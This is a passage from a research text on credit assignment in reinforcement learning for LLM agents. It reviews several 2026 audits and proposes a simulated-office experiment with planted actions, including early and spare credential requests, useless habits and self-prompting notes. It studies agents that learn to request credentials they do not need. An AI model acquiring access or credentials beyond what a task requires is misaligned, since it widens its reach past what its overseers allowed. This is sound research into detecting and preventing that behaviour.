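The method in this test measured visible progress rather than an action's effect on success. An exact forecast of success would rise when the agent made a look-up it might have skipped. Zhou and colleagues also built a small artificial task with known necessary steps and varied how many of them the checker could verify separately. Concentrating credit on verified steps worked better than spreading it evenly only when the checker could verify more than about 80% of the necessary steps. In tasks like these,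 giving too little credit to a useful acquisition can do more harm than giving some credit to an incidental habit.

Two other papers check which steps receive credit. *Self-Credit* (2026) reports that turns with extra credit found the documents needed to answer a research question more precisely than randomly selected turns did. Finding such a document is a reasonable sign of a useful acquisition, although the agent may have found it twice or already known the answer. *My FAULT* (2026) compares penalties in 300 failed episodes with a language model's judgement of the decisive error. In 82 episodes, the most heavily penalised step was exactly the one the model had chosen. That test concerns mistakes and includes no habits known to have no effect.

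Haiyue Zhang's audit compares scores with real reruns, but it plants no known effects, so the rerun results are uncertain too. Zhang notes that another 2026 paper, Shah's *Causal Agent Replay*, plants known effects. *Causal Agent Replay* uses them to validate a rerun method on artificial causal models rather than to train agents.

### An experiment with planted actions

A direct test could use a simulated office in which an agent completes ordinary computer tasks over about 60 turns. The simulator would save its full state at every turn and decide success from probabilities that the researchers set. They would add five kinds of action:

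| Planted action | Effect on success | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting a credential early in the episode | Raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 | Delayed acquisition |
| Looking up an account number | Success is impossible without it | Acquisition that changes nothing in the environment |
| Twenty habits, such as copying files | None | False credit and drift |
| Obtaining a spare credential | Raises it from 0.76 to 0.80 | Rarely useful acquisition |
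| Writing a note that prompts the request | None, except through the agent's later choice | Self-prompting |

The figures for each credential would apply when the agent has the other things it needs. Before the main training, the researchers would fine-tune the agent on example episodes so that it took most of these actions about half the time. In some versions, as in the harder cases above, particular habits would follow the request 90% of the time or occur in every episode.

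The experiment tracks twenty habits because one would reveal little. If credit is only noisy, some habits become more common and others less, and their average frequency hardly changes, so the researchers would have to measure how far each habit moves from its starting frequency. Twenty habits in each of ten training runs would give 200 measurements, though habits in the same run would not be independent because they share a network.

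The comparison would include GRPO, a RUDDER-style forecast, COCOA with a classifier for the planted actions, GraphHCA, RELACE and reruns. Each would get the same number of generated tokens and environment steps. Two further groups would serve as controls:

- One would receive exact credit for the planted actions, computed from the known probabilities and the policy's current behaviour, and GRPO's credit for everything else.
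- The other would receive a method's own credits shuffled among the steps of each episode, which preserves their sizes but removes the information about which action earned them.

Every group would train both with and without a cost of 0.01 per action.

Detecting the effect of an action that is rarely useful would take many episodes, but no more than current training runs provide. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run of 300 updates with 16 groups of eight episodes each. That makes 38,400 episodes, more than 20 times the 1,700 needed to detect the spare's effect under a fixed policy. Repeating the training runs would take more resources than collecting enough episodes. In Zhang's survey, only 9 of 27 audited papers on agents and multi-agent systems reported repeated training.

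The researchers would save each agent at several points in training and compare the credit assigned to each action with its true effect. For most planted actions, that effect follows from the simulator's settings and the policy's later choices. For the note, the researchers would also rerun the agent from saved states, once letting it choose its later actions and once replaying the recorded ones. They would report the average error and the noise separately, because more episodes would reduce only the noise.

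The final test would use new tasks without further training. In half of them, the credential would make no difference. Each task would appear in two versions, one with wording that had accompanied useful requests during training and one without it, as in Yang and colleagues' design. The researchers would count requests, look-ups, spares and habits in every version.

The exact-credit group would make the results easier to interpret. If the GRPO agents kept their habits and the exact-credit agents did not, the likely cause would be noise in GRPO's credit. If a learned method gave copying a positive average credit where the exact value was zero, the error would come from its model or its description of the state. If the exact-credit agents also requested useless credentials in new tasks, better credit assignment would not solve the problem. The developers would need training tasks in which the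 request is useless and a penalty for making it.
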